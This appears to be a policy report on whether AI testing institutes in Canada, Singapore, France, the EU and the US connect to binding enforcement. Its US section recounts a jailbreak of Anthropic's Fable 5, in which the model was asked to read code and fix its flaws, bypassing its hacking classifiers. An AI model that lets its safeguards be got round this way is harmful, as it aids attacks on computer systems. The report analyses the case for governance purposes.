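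Researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission before August 2026, urging it to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few developers with the most capable models. She also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. The November open letter that Uuk summarized called for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also argued that the EU needs ways to verify what developers declare about their models, such as computing power used and test results.

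Experience with the Digital Services Act supports part of this argument. Christoph observes that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission requested information and published preliminary findings, well before it fined anyone. He also warns that AI developers will conclude that the AI Office does not want a confrontation if its first dialogues with them produce only vague assurances.

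Opening proceedings early is therefore easier to justify than imposing an early fine. It would show developers that the Commission is willing to act, without committing it to a penalty it might have to defend on weak legal grounds. A quick fine would be easier to justify against a developer that refused to answer questions or give access to a model, because the Commission could prove the refusal without establishing how dangerous the model was.

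## Who can act when the institute cannot: Canada, Singapore and France

In Canada, Singapore and France, the institute that tests a model can only advise, so only another body can order the developer to act. Each country has regulators that can investigate AI companies, but their powers mostly cover personal data, harmful online content and regulated businesses such as banks. None of the three has a national law that lets a regulator take a frontier model off the market because of what the model can do. In France, the European Commission can do so under the AI Act. A Canadian bill that might have led to such a power never passed.

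### The Canadian act that lapsed

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was the third part of Bill C-27, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2022 along with a reform of privacy law. It would have applied to "high-impact" AI systems, which the government planned to define later by regulation. A company responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce its risks, publish a plain description of it, and tell the minister if the system caused or was likely to cause material harm.

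The minister would have gained the power to:

- demand the company's records;
- order an audit at the company's expense;
- order the company to fix the problems that the audit found;
- order it to stop using or offering a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

A company that broke the main rules could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. For the worst offenses, such as knowingly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious harm and did cause it, the maximum would have been C$25 million or 5%.

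An AI and Data Commissioner would have helped the minister enforce the act. Critics objected that the commissioner would be an official in the industry department, which also promotes Canadian AI companies. The Canadian institute later became part of the same department, so it could easily have passed a finding to the commissioner, although the bill predated the institute and gave it no formal role.

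The original bill did not mention general-purpose AI. In November 2023 the government proposed amendments that would have added duties for companies offering it, but Parliament never voted on them. Mondaq's *Ottawa Tables Long-awaited Federal Privacy Reform Legislation* reports that the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The government had expected to need at least two years after passage to write the regulations. Even if Parliament had passed the bill in January 2025, the act would probably not have been in force at the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026.

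### What Canadian regulators can do now

Unlike the institute, Canada's federal privacy commissioner can summon witnesses, demand documents and enter business premises, but only to investigate whether a company has mishandled personal information. The commissioner opened an investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT in April 2023, and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined in May.

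The federal commissioner cannot issue binding orders or fines at the end of an investigation, according to CityNews' *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026). If a company rejects the commissioner's recommendations, the commissioner has to ask the Federal Court for an order, which can take years. In April 2019 the commissioner found that Facebook had broken privacy law in the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which an app collected users' data for political profiling. Facebook disputed the finding, and the commissioner did not win in court until September 2024.

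Some provincial privacy regulators have more power than the federal commissioner. Those in British Columbia and Alberta can issue binding orders, and Quebec's can also fine a company up to C$10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover. A developer that ignored the federal commissioner might therefore still have to obey a provincial regulator, though only on questions of personal information.

These powers would have been of little use in the Tumbler Ridge case. Federal privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information in a life-threatening emergency but does not require it to. The privacy commissioner would therefore have had no clear basis for acting against OpenAI merely for not calling the police.

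Testing the model might not have helped either. Solomon said in April that OpenAI's technology had flagged the shooter's account but that human assessors had decided not to report it to the police. Narcity reported that Marc Miller, the culture minister, called this "fundamentally a human error" at the same event. To prevent a similar failure, a regulator would need authority over the company's procedures as well as its model.

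### Two bills and a new regulator

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced two bills that would create such a regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. CityNews' *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies* (2026) describes both bills.

Miller introduced Bill C-34, on digital safety, on 10 June. It would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly". They would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, and have protocols for intervening in a crisis involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Six weeks earlier, the government had not decided whether the bill would cover chatbots.

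Solomon introduced Bill C-36, a privacy bill, on 15 June. It would transfer the federal privacy commissioner's responsibility for the private sector to the new commission. It would also require companies to explain how they use automated systems to make significant decisions about people, and how those people can challenge the results.

The commission could issue binding orders and fines. CityNews reports that fines under the privacy bill could reach C$25 million or 5% of global revenue for the most serious offenses. Mondaq gives a maximum of C$10 million or 3%, which is probably the limit for penalties that the commission could impose without a prosecution. The privacy part of Bill C-27 had the same two maximums.

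Developers would have time to prepare. Officials said in June that setting up the commission would take 18 months, so it could hardly have started before the end of 2027 even if Parliament had passed the bills immediately.

The bills do not revive the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Mondaq describes this as a deliberate choice, encouraged by stakeholders, to separate privacy reform from AI regulation. The commission could order a developer to improve how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user. It would have a weaker legal basis for acting if the institute found that a model could help design a dangerous virus. Instructions for making a weapon might count as harmful content in a chatbot's answer, but a duty about chatbots might not cover a model that a developer sells only to other businesses.

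For now, the institute reports to the minister. In April, Solomon announced that it was examining OpenAI's protocols and promised "we will get accountability", CityNews reported. But if the institute sends him a worrying report, no AI law lets him order the company to change anything. He can put public pressure on the company or propose new legislation. No published rule requires him to respond to the institute, or requires the institute to alert the privacy commissioner.

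### Singapore: no general AI law

Singapore's government has chosen not to pass a general AI law. It argues that existing laws cover much of the harm AI can do, that the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules, and that Parliament can pass a narrow law when a particular problem appears. In October 2024, for example, Parliament passed a ban, which applies during elections, on realistic AI-generated or manipulated videos and images that show candidates saying or doing things they did not.

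The policy also suits a small country that wants to attract AI companies and gets most of its frontier models from abroad. A large developer could respond to a demanding law by releasing its models in Singapore later, or not at all. The EU has less reason to worry about this because few developers would give up its market.

Regulators can still act against companies that develop or use AI, mainly under three sets of rules.

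| Rules | Regulator | Whom they bind | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act | Personal Data Protection Commission | Organizations that collect, use or disclose personal data | Order them to stop using data or to destroy it; fine them up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher |
| Financial supervision laws | Monetary Authority of Singapore | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Inspect them, issue binding directions and restrict their business |
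| Online safety rules in the Broadcasting Act | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | Social media services | Order them to block harmful content for users in Singapore; have internet providers block a service that refuses |

The data protection rules are the most likely to apply directly to model developers, because developers train models on large amounts of text that may include personal data. In March 2024 the commission published advisory guidelines on when the act, which is binding, allows companies to use such data to develop AI without people's consent.

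The maximum fine depends on turnover in Singapore, so it is modest for a global company. A developer with an annual turnover of S$300 million in Singapore could be fined at most S$30 million, however much it earned elsewhere. An order to destroy data could cost more than the fine if the developer had to retrain a model without that data, though it is unclear under the act whether a trained model counts as personal data.

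The financial rules affect developers through their customers. In 2018 the Monetary Authority published principles for the fair and accountable use of AI. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines under which financial firms would keep an inventory of the AI they use, assess the risks and apply suitable controls, including for AI agents. If the authority decided a bank could not control a model, it could make the bank stop using the model. The developer would lose a customer but could still sell the model to others.

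The Broadcasting Act covers content on social media whether a person or an AI model produced it. It binds the platform where the content appears, so it directly affects a developer only if the developer also runs a social network. In November 2025 Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which provides for a commission that can order the removal of harmful material, including deepfakes, after a victim complains. A removal order does not require the developer to change the model that made the deepfake.

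### The IMDA's several roles

Of the three countries, Singapore has the most closely linked tester and regulator. The IMDA, which is in overall charge of the institute, is also by law the Personal Data Protection Commission, and it enforces the Broadcasting Act's rules on online safety. It also promotes the digital industry and publishes voluntary guidance and tools for AI developers, including the AI Verify testing framework.

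The institute's researchers at Nanyang Technological University could therefore report a finding to an agency that has some binding powers. Their joint study with South Korea, for example, tested whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. If a similar test showed that a popular agent regularly exposed customers' records, the IMDA could open a data protection investigation. It would probably start with the company that used the agent to handle the records, since the act makes that company responsible for protecting them. It might also investigate the developer if the developer processed the data on its own servers.

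But no published rule requires the institute to refer findings to the IMDA's regulatory staff, or requires those staff to act on them. The arrangement can also discourage candor, because a developer may reasonably suspect that what it tells the institute will reach an agency that could fine it. A written limit on how the IMDA can use test results would reduce that concern but also weaken the link between testing and enforcement.

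The IMDA's powers do not cover the risks that frontier testing is mainly about. If the institute found that a model could carry out cyberattacks on its own, neither data protection law nor the online safety rules would let the IMDA order the developer to withdraw it. The government would have to persuade the developer, find a power in another law, such as a cybersecurity law, or ask Parliament for new legislation.

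### France: systems in Paris, models in Brussels

In France, the EU's AI Act divides responsibility between national authorities and the Commission. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning products that people use, such as software for ranking job applicants. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, including those from the French developer Mistral.

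A 2026 amendment shifted more supervision to Brussels. According to a report from the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, the proposal gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising two kinds of AI system: those whose provider also made the general-purpose model inside them, and those built into a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, belongs to the first group. The European Union's *Règlement 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, calls on the Commission and national authorities to avoid overlapping supervision and inconsistent interpretations.

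French authorities are therefore mostly responsible for products that one company builds on another company's model, and for specialized AI that uses no general-purpose model. If a hospital used a diagnostic tool built on a Mistral model, a French authority could examine the tool, but only the Commission could order Mistral to change the model.

According to the Sénat's report, France asked during the negotiations for member states to be free to organize supervision as they wished, but only partly succeeded. President Emmanuel Macron also criticized the December 2023 agreement for regulating foundation models, the large models that companies adapt for many uses, more heavily than other countries did.

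### Authorities waiting for a law

The AI Act required member states to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Under the French plan, seventeen authorities would supervise AI systems, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*. Three of them would cover most uses:

- the CNIL, the data protection authority, with 15 use cases;
- the DGCCRF, the government's consumer protection and anti-fraud service, with 14;
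- Arcom, the regulator of broadcasting and online communication, with 7.

The government put the designations into a bill that adapts French law to many EU rules at once. The Sénat passed it at first reading on 18 February 2026, under an accelerated procedure (Sénat, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, 2026). Even so, in a July presentation, the ACPR, France's banking and insurance supervisor, told firms that it was assuming it would become the authority for AI in finance, but that Parliament still had to approve this (*Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans le secteur financier*, 2026).

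On 25 November the economy minister presented another bill of the same kind to the cabinet, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). Its 52 articles cover subjects as varied as foreign investment, environmental crime and the AI Act. actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*, published on 3 December, reported that Parliament had not yet adopted the earlier bill and called the new one's future uncertain. Sixteen months after the EU's deadline, the French authorities were still waiting for the law that would give them their powers under the AI Act.

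Once they have those powers, they will be able to demand documents about a system, order the company to correct or withdraw it, and impose large fines. The delay matters more for the practices the act bans outright, including some forms of social scoring, because those bans have applied since February 2025. It matters less for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, because the proposal behind the 2026 amendment allowed the rules for these systems to wait until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

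The authorities can meanwhile use the powers they already have. The CNIL can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover under EU data protection law, and order it to stop using personal data. It carried out 321 inspections and imposed 87 sanctions in 2024, according to Alliancy's *Services d'État*, an interview with Éric Delisle, who heads one of the CNIL's legal departments. The CNIL leads cases about Mistral's use of data across the EU because Mistral is based in Paris. The Irish regulator normally leads cases about American developers with their European headquarters in Dublin.

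### From INESIA to Brussels

INESIA's program for 2026 and 2027 includes a project to give the national authorities tools for testing AI. An authority that supervises toys or bank loans may have no AI engineers, and building a separate laboratory for each of the seventeen authorities would be wasteful.

Under the government's plan for enforcing the act, published in September 2025, two of INESIA's four members, ANSSI and PEReN, are also to give all the authorities technical support on cybersecurity and AI. This links testing to enforcement, but mainly for AI systems. An authority would use INESIA's tools or advice in its own investigation and make its own decision. The program does not require an authority to open a case when an INESIA member discovers a problem.

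A finding about a frontier model has to go to the Commission. If ANSSI tested a new American model and found that it could break into French hospitals' networks, the agency could warn the hospitals, but no French authority could use the AI Act to restrict the model.

The AI Act gives national authorities two formal ways to seek the Commission's help. Under Article 88, an authority that supervises AI systems can ask the Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models if the authority needs this to do its own job. Under Article 75, an authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The office then has up to 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant.

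INESIA cannot use either route itself, because it is not one of the authorities that supervise AI systems under the act. It would have to work through one of those authorities, and they still need the French law.

ANSSI could also contact the AI Office informally. The economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, which helps to steer INESIA, represents France on the EU's AI Board and could raise the matter there. An informal warning might be enough, since the AI Office can investigate a systemic risk without a complaint from a member state. But the Office does not have to reply to such a warning, and the Commission could not order the developer to reduce the risk based on ANSSI's test alone. It would first have to arrange its own evaluation.

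The Commission could speed this up by appointing experts from one of INESIA's members to carry out the evaluation. Inria's researchers would be obvious candidates. LNE has the experience, but any recent commercial testing for a developer would count against its independence. French expertise would then lead to a binding decision, although the Commission would choose the experts and make the decision.

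France could have linked testing more directly to regulation for the AI systems it supervises. In January 2024, Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* proposed an evaluation center that would grow into an AI authority created by statute. The authority would test the most advanced AI and help companies comply with the AI Act. The government adopted the idea of a center but divided regulation among existing authorities. Those authorities know their own industries better than a new one would, but a developer whose product is used in several industries may have to deal with several of them.

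### Should the tester also be the regulator?

The main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that it encourages candor. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw may call its lawyers before asking a tester for help if the tester can punish it. Transport safety offers a precedent. Canada's Transportation Safety Board investigates air, rail, marine and pipeline accidents without assigning legal blame, while the transport department makes and enforces most of the rules. This lets pilots and engineers admit mistakes to the board with less fear of the consequences.

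The comparison is imperfect because the Canadian board can compel people to give evidence, while an AI safety institute that can neither compel nor punish depends entirely on companies' goodwill. Removing the threat of punishment does not by itself make a company open. The Canadian institute could not fine OpenAI, yet eight weeks after Solomon's March call with the company's chief executive, the two sides were still discussing what OpenAI would share. The Schwartz Reisman Institute noted in 2024 that critics of Britain's institute blamed its voluntary approach for very limited cooperation from companies, and suggested that Canada offer incentives to take part.

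Separating the institute from regulators also helps it build expertise. Researchers often want to publish uncertain results and revise them, whereas a regulator needs evidence that will hold up in court. A separate institute can concentrate on improving its tests, and several regulators can share its staff, as France intends. Engineers who dislike legal procedure may be more willing to work there.

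The drawback of separating testing from enforcement is that a finding may lead to no action. Institut Montaigne argued that evaluation can be a minimum safety net in countries without strict rules, because it allows public authorities to step in when a risk is unacceptable. That works only if some authority has the power to step in. In Canada and Singapore, a developer could legally keep selling a model even after an institute had shown convincingly that it was too dangerous to sell. Separation can also delay action where a regulator does exist, because the regulator may have to repeat the institute's tests before it can act on the results.

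A regulator can reduce the problem of candor by separating advice from punishment internally. Delisle says that the CNIL does this. Companies can consult it for free before they start a project, and if they report a problem themselves, it prefers to help them fix it. It turns to sanctions if dialogue fails or the case is serious. Developers still have to trust the CNIL to keep the two functions apart, but its record gives them some basis for judging whether it does.

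Another solution is to keep the two bodies separate but require one to respond to the other, as Canada's transport law does. A minister who receives a recommendation from the Transportation Safety Board has 90 days to state in writing what the government will do, or why it will not act. Similarly, the AI Act gives the AI Office two weeks to decide what to do about an alert from the scientific panel.

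A duty to reply would be sensible in all three countries, because it would make it harder for a government to ignore its institute while leaving the institute free to work with developers. It would be most useful in France, where the Commission already has the power to act on a finding about a frontier model. In Canada and Singapore, a minister could truthfully reply that no law allowed the government to stop the developer, but Parliament would at least learn which power the government lacked.

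## When another department acts: the US export order of June 2026

The United States, like Canada and Singapore, has no AI law that lets an official take a frontier model off the market. But on 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export control law to order Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. The US center is part of Lutnick's department, but its tests reportedly had little effect on the decision.

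### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are versions of one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking.

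Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call on 11 June. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

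On 12 June senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two sides describe that afternoon differently, but in both accounts Anthropic had only hours to respond. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico article, quotes a White House official calling the order a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic denied there had been any begging and said the company was given only a 90-minute deadline to take the models down, with no details of the threat.

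Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. He required a license for giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide by 10 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing that the models would have to go offline. Lutnick, who was acting at President Trump's direction, replied that this was the goal.

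### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what led him to that conclusion.

Other officials gave more specific reasons outside the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the administration also suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White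 House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

Trust had suffered before the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to the 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to impose export controls that some of them already wanted.

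Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read certain code and fix the flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar gaps.

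Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

Anthropic had an interest in these results, but outsiders could repeat the tests on the other models, whereas the government published no evidence that anyone could check. The government had a stronger argument about what the jailbreak might lead to. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, so officials had reason to take any bypass seriously until someone had established how far it went. That could justify a short pause for Fable 5, but it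 does not explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners. The suspicion about Chinese access would explain that better.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within two days. The order had no end date and no list of conditions for lifting it, so the company had to learn in meetings what officials would accept.

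In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under the order. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. But the classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

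### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls on civilian technology, usually through published rules. But BIS can also notify a single company that it needs a license for particular exports because there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will get the item. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, binds the company as soon as it arrives, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or hear from the company first. Anthropic could then have applied for a license, but it would have had to keep foreign users out while it waited.

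According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters covered specific customers, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreign national. The regulation he cited, however, concerns military intelligence users from a limited set of countries.

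He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. On 18 June four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process that the same section requires. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities as Anthropic's and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

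A company that objects to such a letter has few legal options. Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export control functions from that act, including its sections on judicial review. In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended that Congress repeal a similar exemption in the older export law. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

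Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made such arguments in a lawsuit on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a court to block.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The main legal doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a person in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question and it answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

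The weights are the easiest to fit into export law. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule could cover an engineer from India who works directly with the weights in San Francisco, but not ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

Some of the models' answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Instructions for building a hacking tool could qualify, for example. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone develop.

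That leaves access, where the government's own past positions weaken its case. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of software as outside export controls, as long as the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

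The government's best answer is that a rival can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, access starts to resemble a transfer of technology. In response, the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule does not cover that version. The possibility of slow and incomplete copying has therefore not been enough in the past to bring software under the rule.

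Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, before the text of the letter was public. After it appeared, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The order was probably lawful for foreign employees who handle the weights, if the weights are controlled technology at all, but probably too broad for ordinary users. These legal doubts did not help Anthropic much, because ignoring the letter would have meant risking prosecution while waiting for a court to settle a new question. Anthropic negotiated instead and got its models back in less than three weeks.

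### What the US center did

The center had probably tested Fable 5 before the order. Anthropic says it worked with the US government and Britain's institute to attack the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that the center's head, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's capabilities.

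None of this had much influence on the 12 June decision. *Transformer* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to Trump, including Sacks, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and calls the center's part peripheral. When officials wanted a technical check of Amazon's findings, they went to the NSA. Voluntary testing therefore does not protect a developer from an order days later, even if the tests go well.

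The center had more influence once the order was in force. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials from 15 June. A US official told Axios that the center and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate, and that Anthropic then made further fixes. Anthropic could normally have ignored the center's advice, but in June, under Lutnick's order, it could not sell the model until officials were satisfied.

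The public cannot tell what the center concluded. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the first changes fell short. A report from the center might have settled the matter, but that same month the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

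### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government also resisted the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, but without a formal order. On 24 June Lutnick told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

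OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, each with the government's approval (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

The center then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the model, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

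That is legally correct. Executive Order 14409 left testing voluntary, and nobody has pointed to another law that obliged OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, so it had good reason to think that refusing could bring a letter like the one Anthropic received, whether or not anyone threatened one.

The center again tested a model but did not decide whether it could be released. Its tests may have helped OpenAI release the model broadly sooner, since the administration wanted testing done before it dropped its objections. However, *Transformer* notes that the companies' published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that Britain's institute found and none that the center found.

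### The government's power and the center's

Lutnick is in charge of both the center, which can test a model but not restrict it, and BIS, which can restrict exports without asking the center for a test. No rule requires either to act on the other's findings. A developer that wants to know what the US government can require of it therefore has to look beyond the center, to laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

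Export control laws are poorly suited to AI safety. An export order restricts foreigners' access, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality might comply and keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available to the public, so such an order would be a poor way to restrict an open-weight model after its release. The June 2026 order also did not restrict Chinese models, which foreign customers could use instead.

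Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) raised that last point in a letter to the administration on 3 August. They warned that customers and allies would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice, and said that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the June order. The senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns. They asked which officials make these decisions, what role the center has, how a company can present evidence or appeal, and what legal authority officials rely on when they ask informally for changes to a model.

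The EU's procedure already settles most of these questions. A developer facing a restriction has the right to know the Commission's grounds, to respond, normally in advance, and to sue. Anthropic had no formal right to be heard before Lutnick's letter took effect and could not use the usual route to court. It also faced possible prosecution, whereas the AI Act provides for fines. However, Anthropic took both models offline within five hours of receiving the letter, and the Commission has not yet shown that it could stop a dangerous model nearly as quickly.

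## Standards and codes that bind indirectly

A developer that ignores a technical standard or a voluntary code of practice breaks no law, but it may lose a government contract, pay more for insurance, do worse in court or face more questions from a regulator. Apart from such standards and codes, the four national institutes have few ways to influence a developer that does not want their advice. The AI Office has binding powers but also relies on a voluntary code.

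### How a voluntary document gains force

Some laws accept adherence to a voluntary code or standard as evidence of compliance. The law sets a general duty, such as reducing systemic risk, and the code or standard describes one way to meet it. A company can choose another way, but must then show that it works.

Buyers can also make guidance binding by writing it into their contracts. NIST's publication 800-171, on protecting sensitive information, was only guidance until the US Defense Department required its contractors to follow it by the end of 2017. The government can now sue a contractor that falsely claims to comply. A company that sells nothing covered by such a contract can still ignore the publication.

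Insurers can charge a company more, or refuse to cover it, if it does not follow a standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard, which draws partly on NIST's work. The largest developers can bear many of their own losses, so insurance probably puts more pressure on the smaller companies that build products on their models.

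In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done, and common practice in the industry is evidence of that but does not settle it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. An AI developer could follow every standard in its industry and still be found negligent if the court thought the standards too low.

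The EU's new product liability rules cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Courts applying them presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Breaking a voluntary code creates no such presumption, though an injured person could still cite the breach as evidence.

A standard or code can also spread to other countries, when another government copies it or a developer applies the same procedures everywhere. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter of the EU code might show which practices will shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide.

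### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the clearest legal effect of the voluntary documents the five governments use. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before developers' duties under the AI Act began.

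Two of the three chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are for every developer of a general-purpose model. The transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, developers agree to respect rightsholders' reservations of their rights when collecting training data, and to set up a way for rightsholders to complain.

The third chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), on safety and security, sets out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. These commitments apply from a model's development through its use. Before release, a developer defines measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and plans safeguards for each level. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;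 loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

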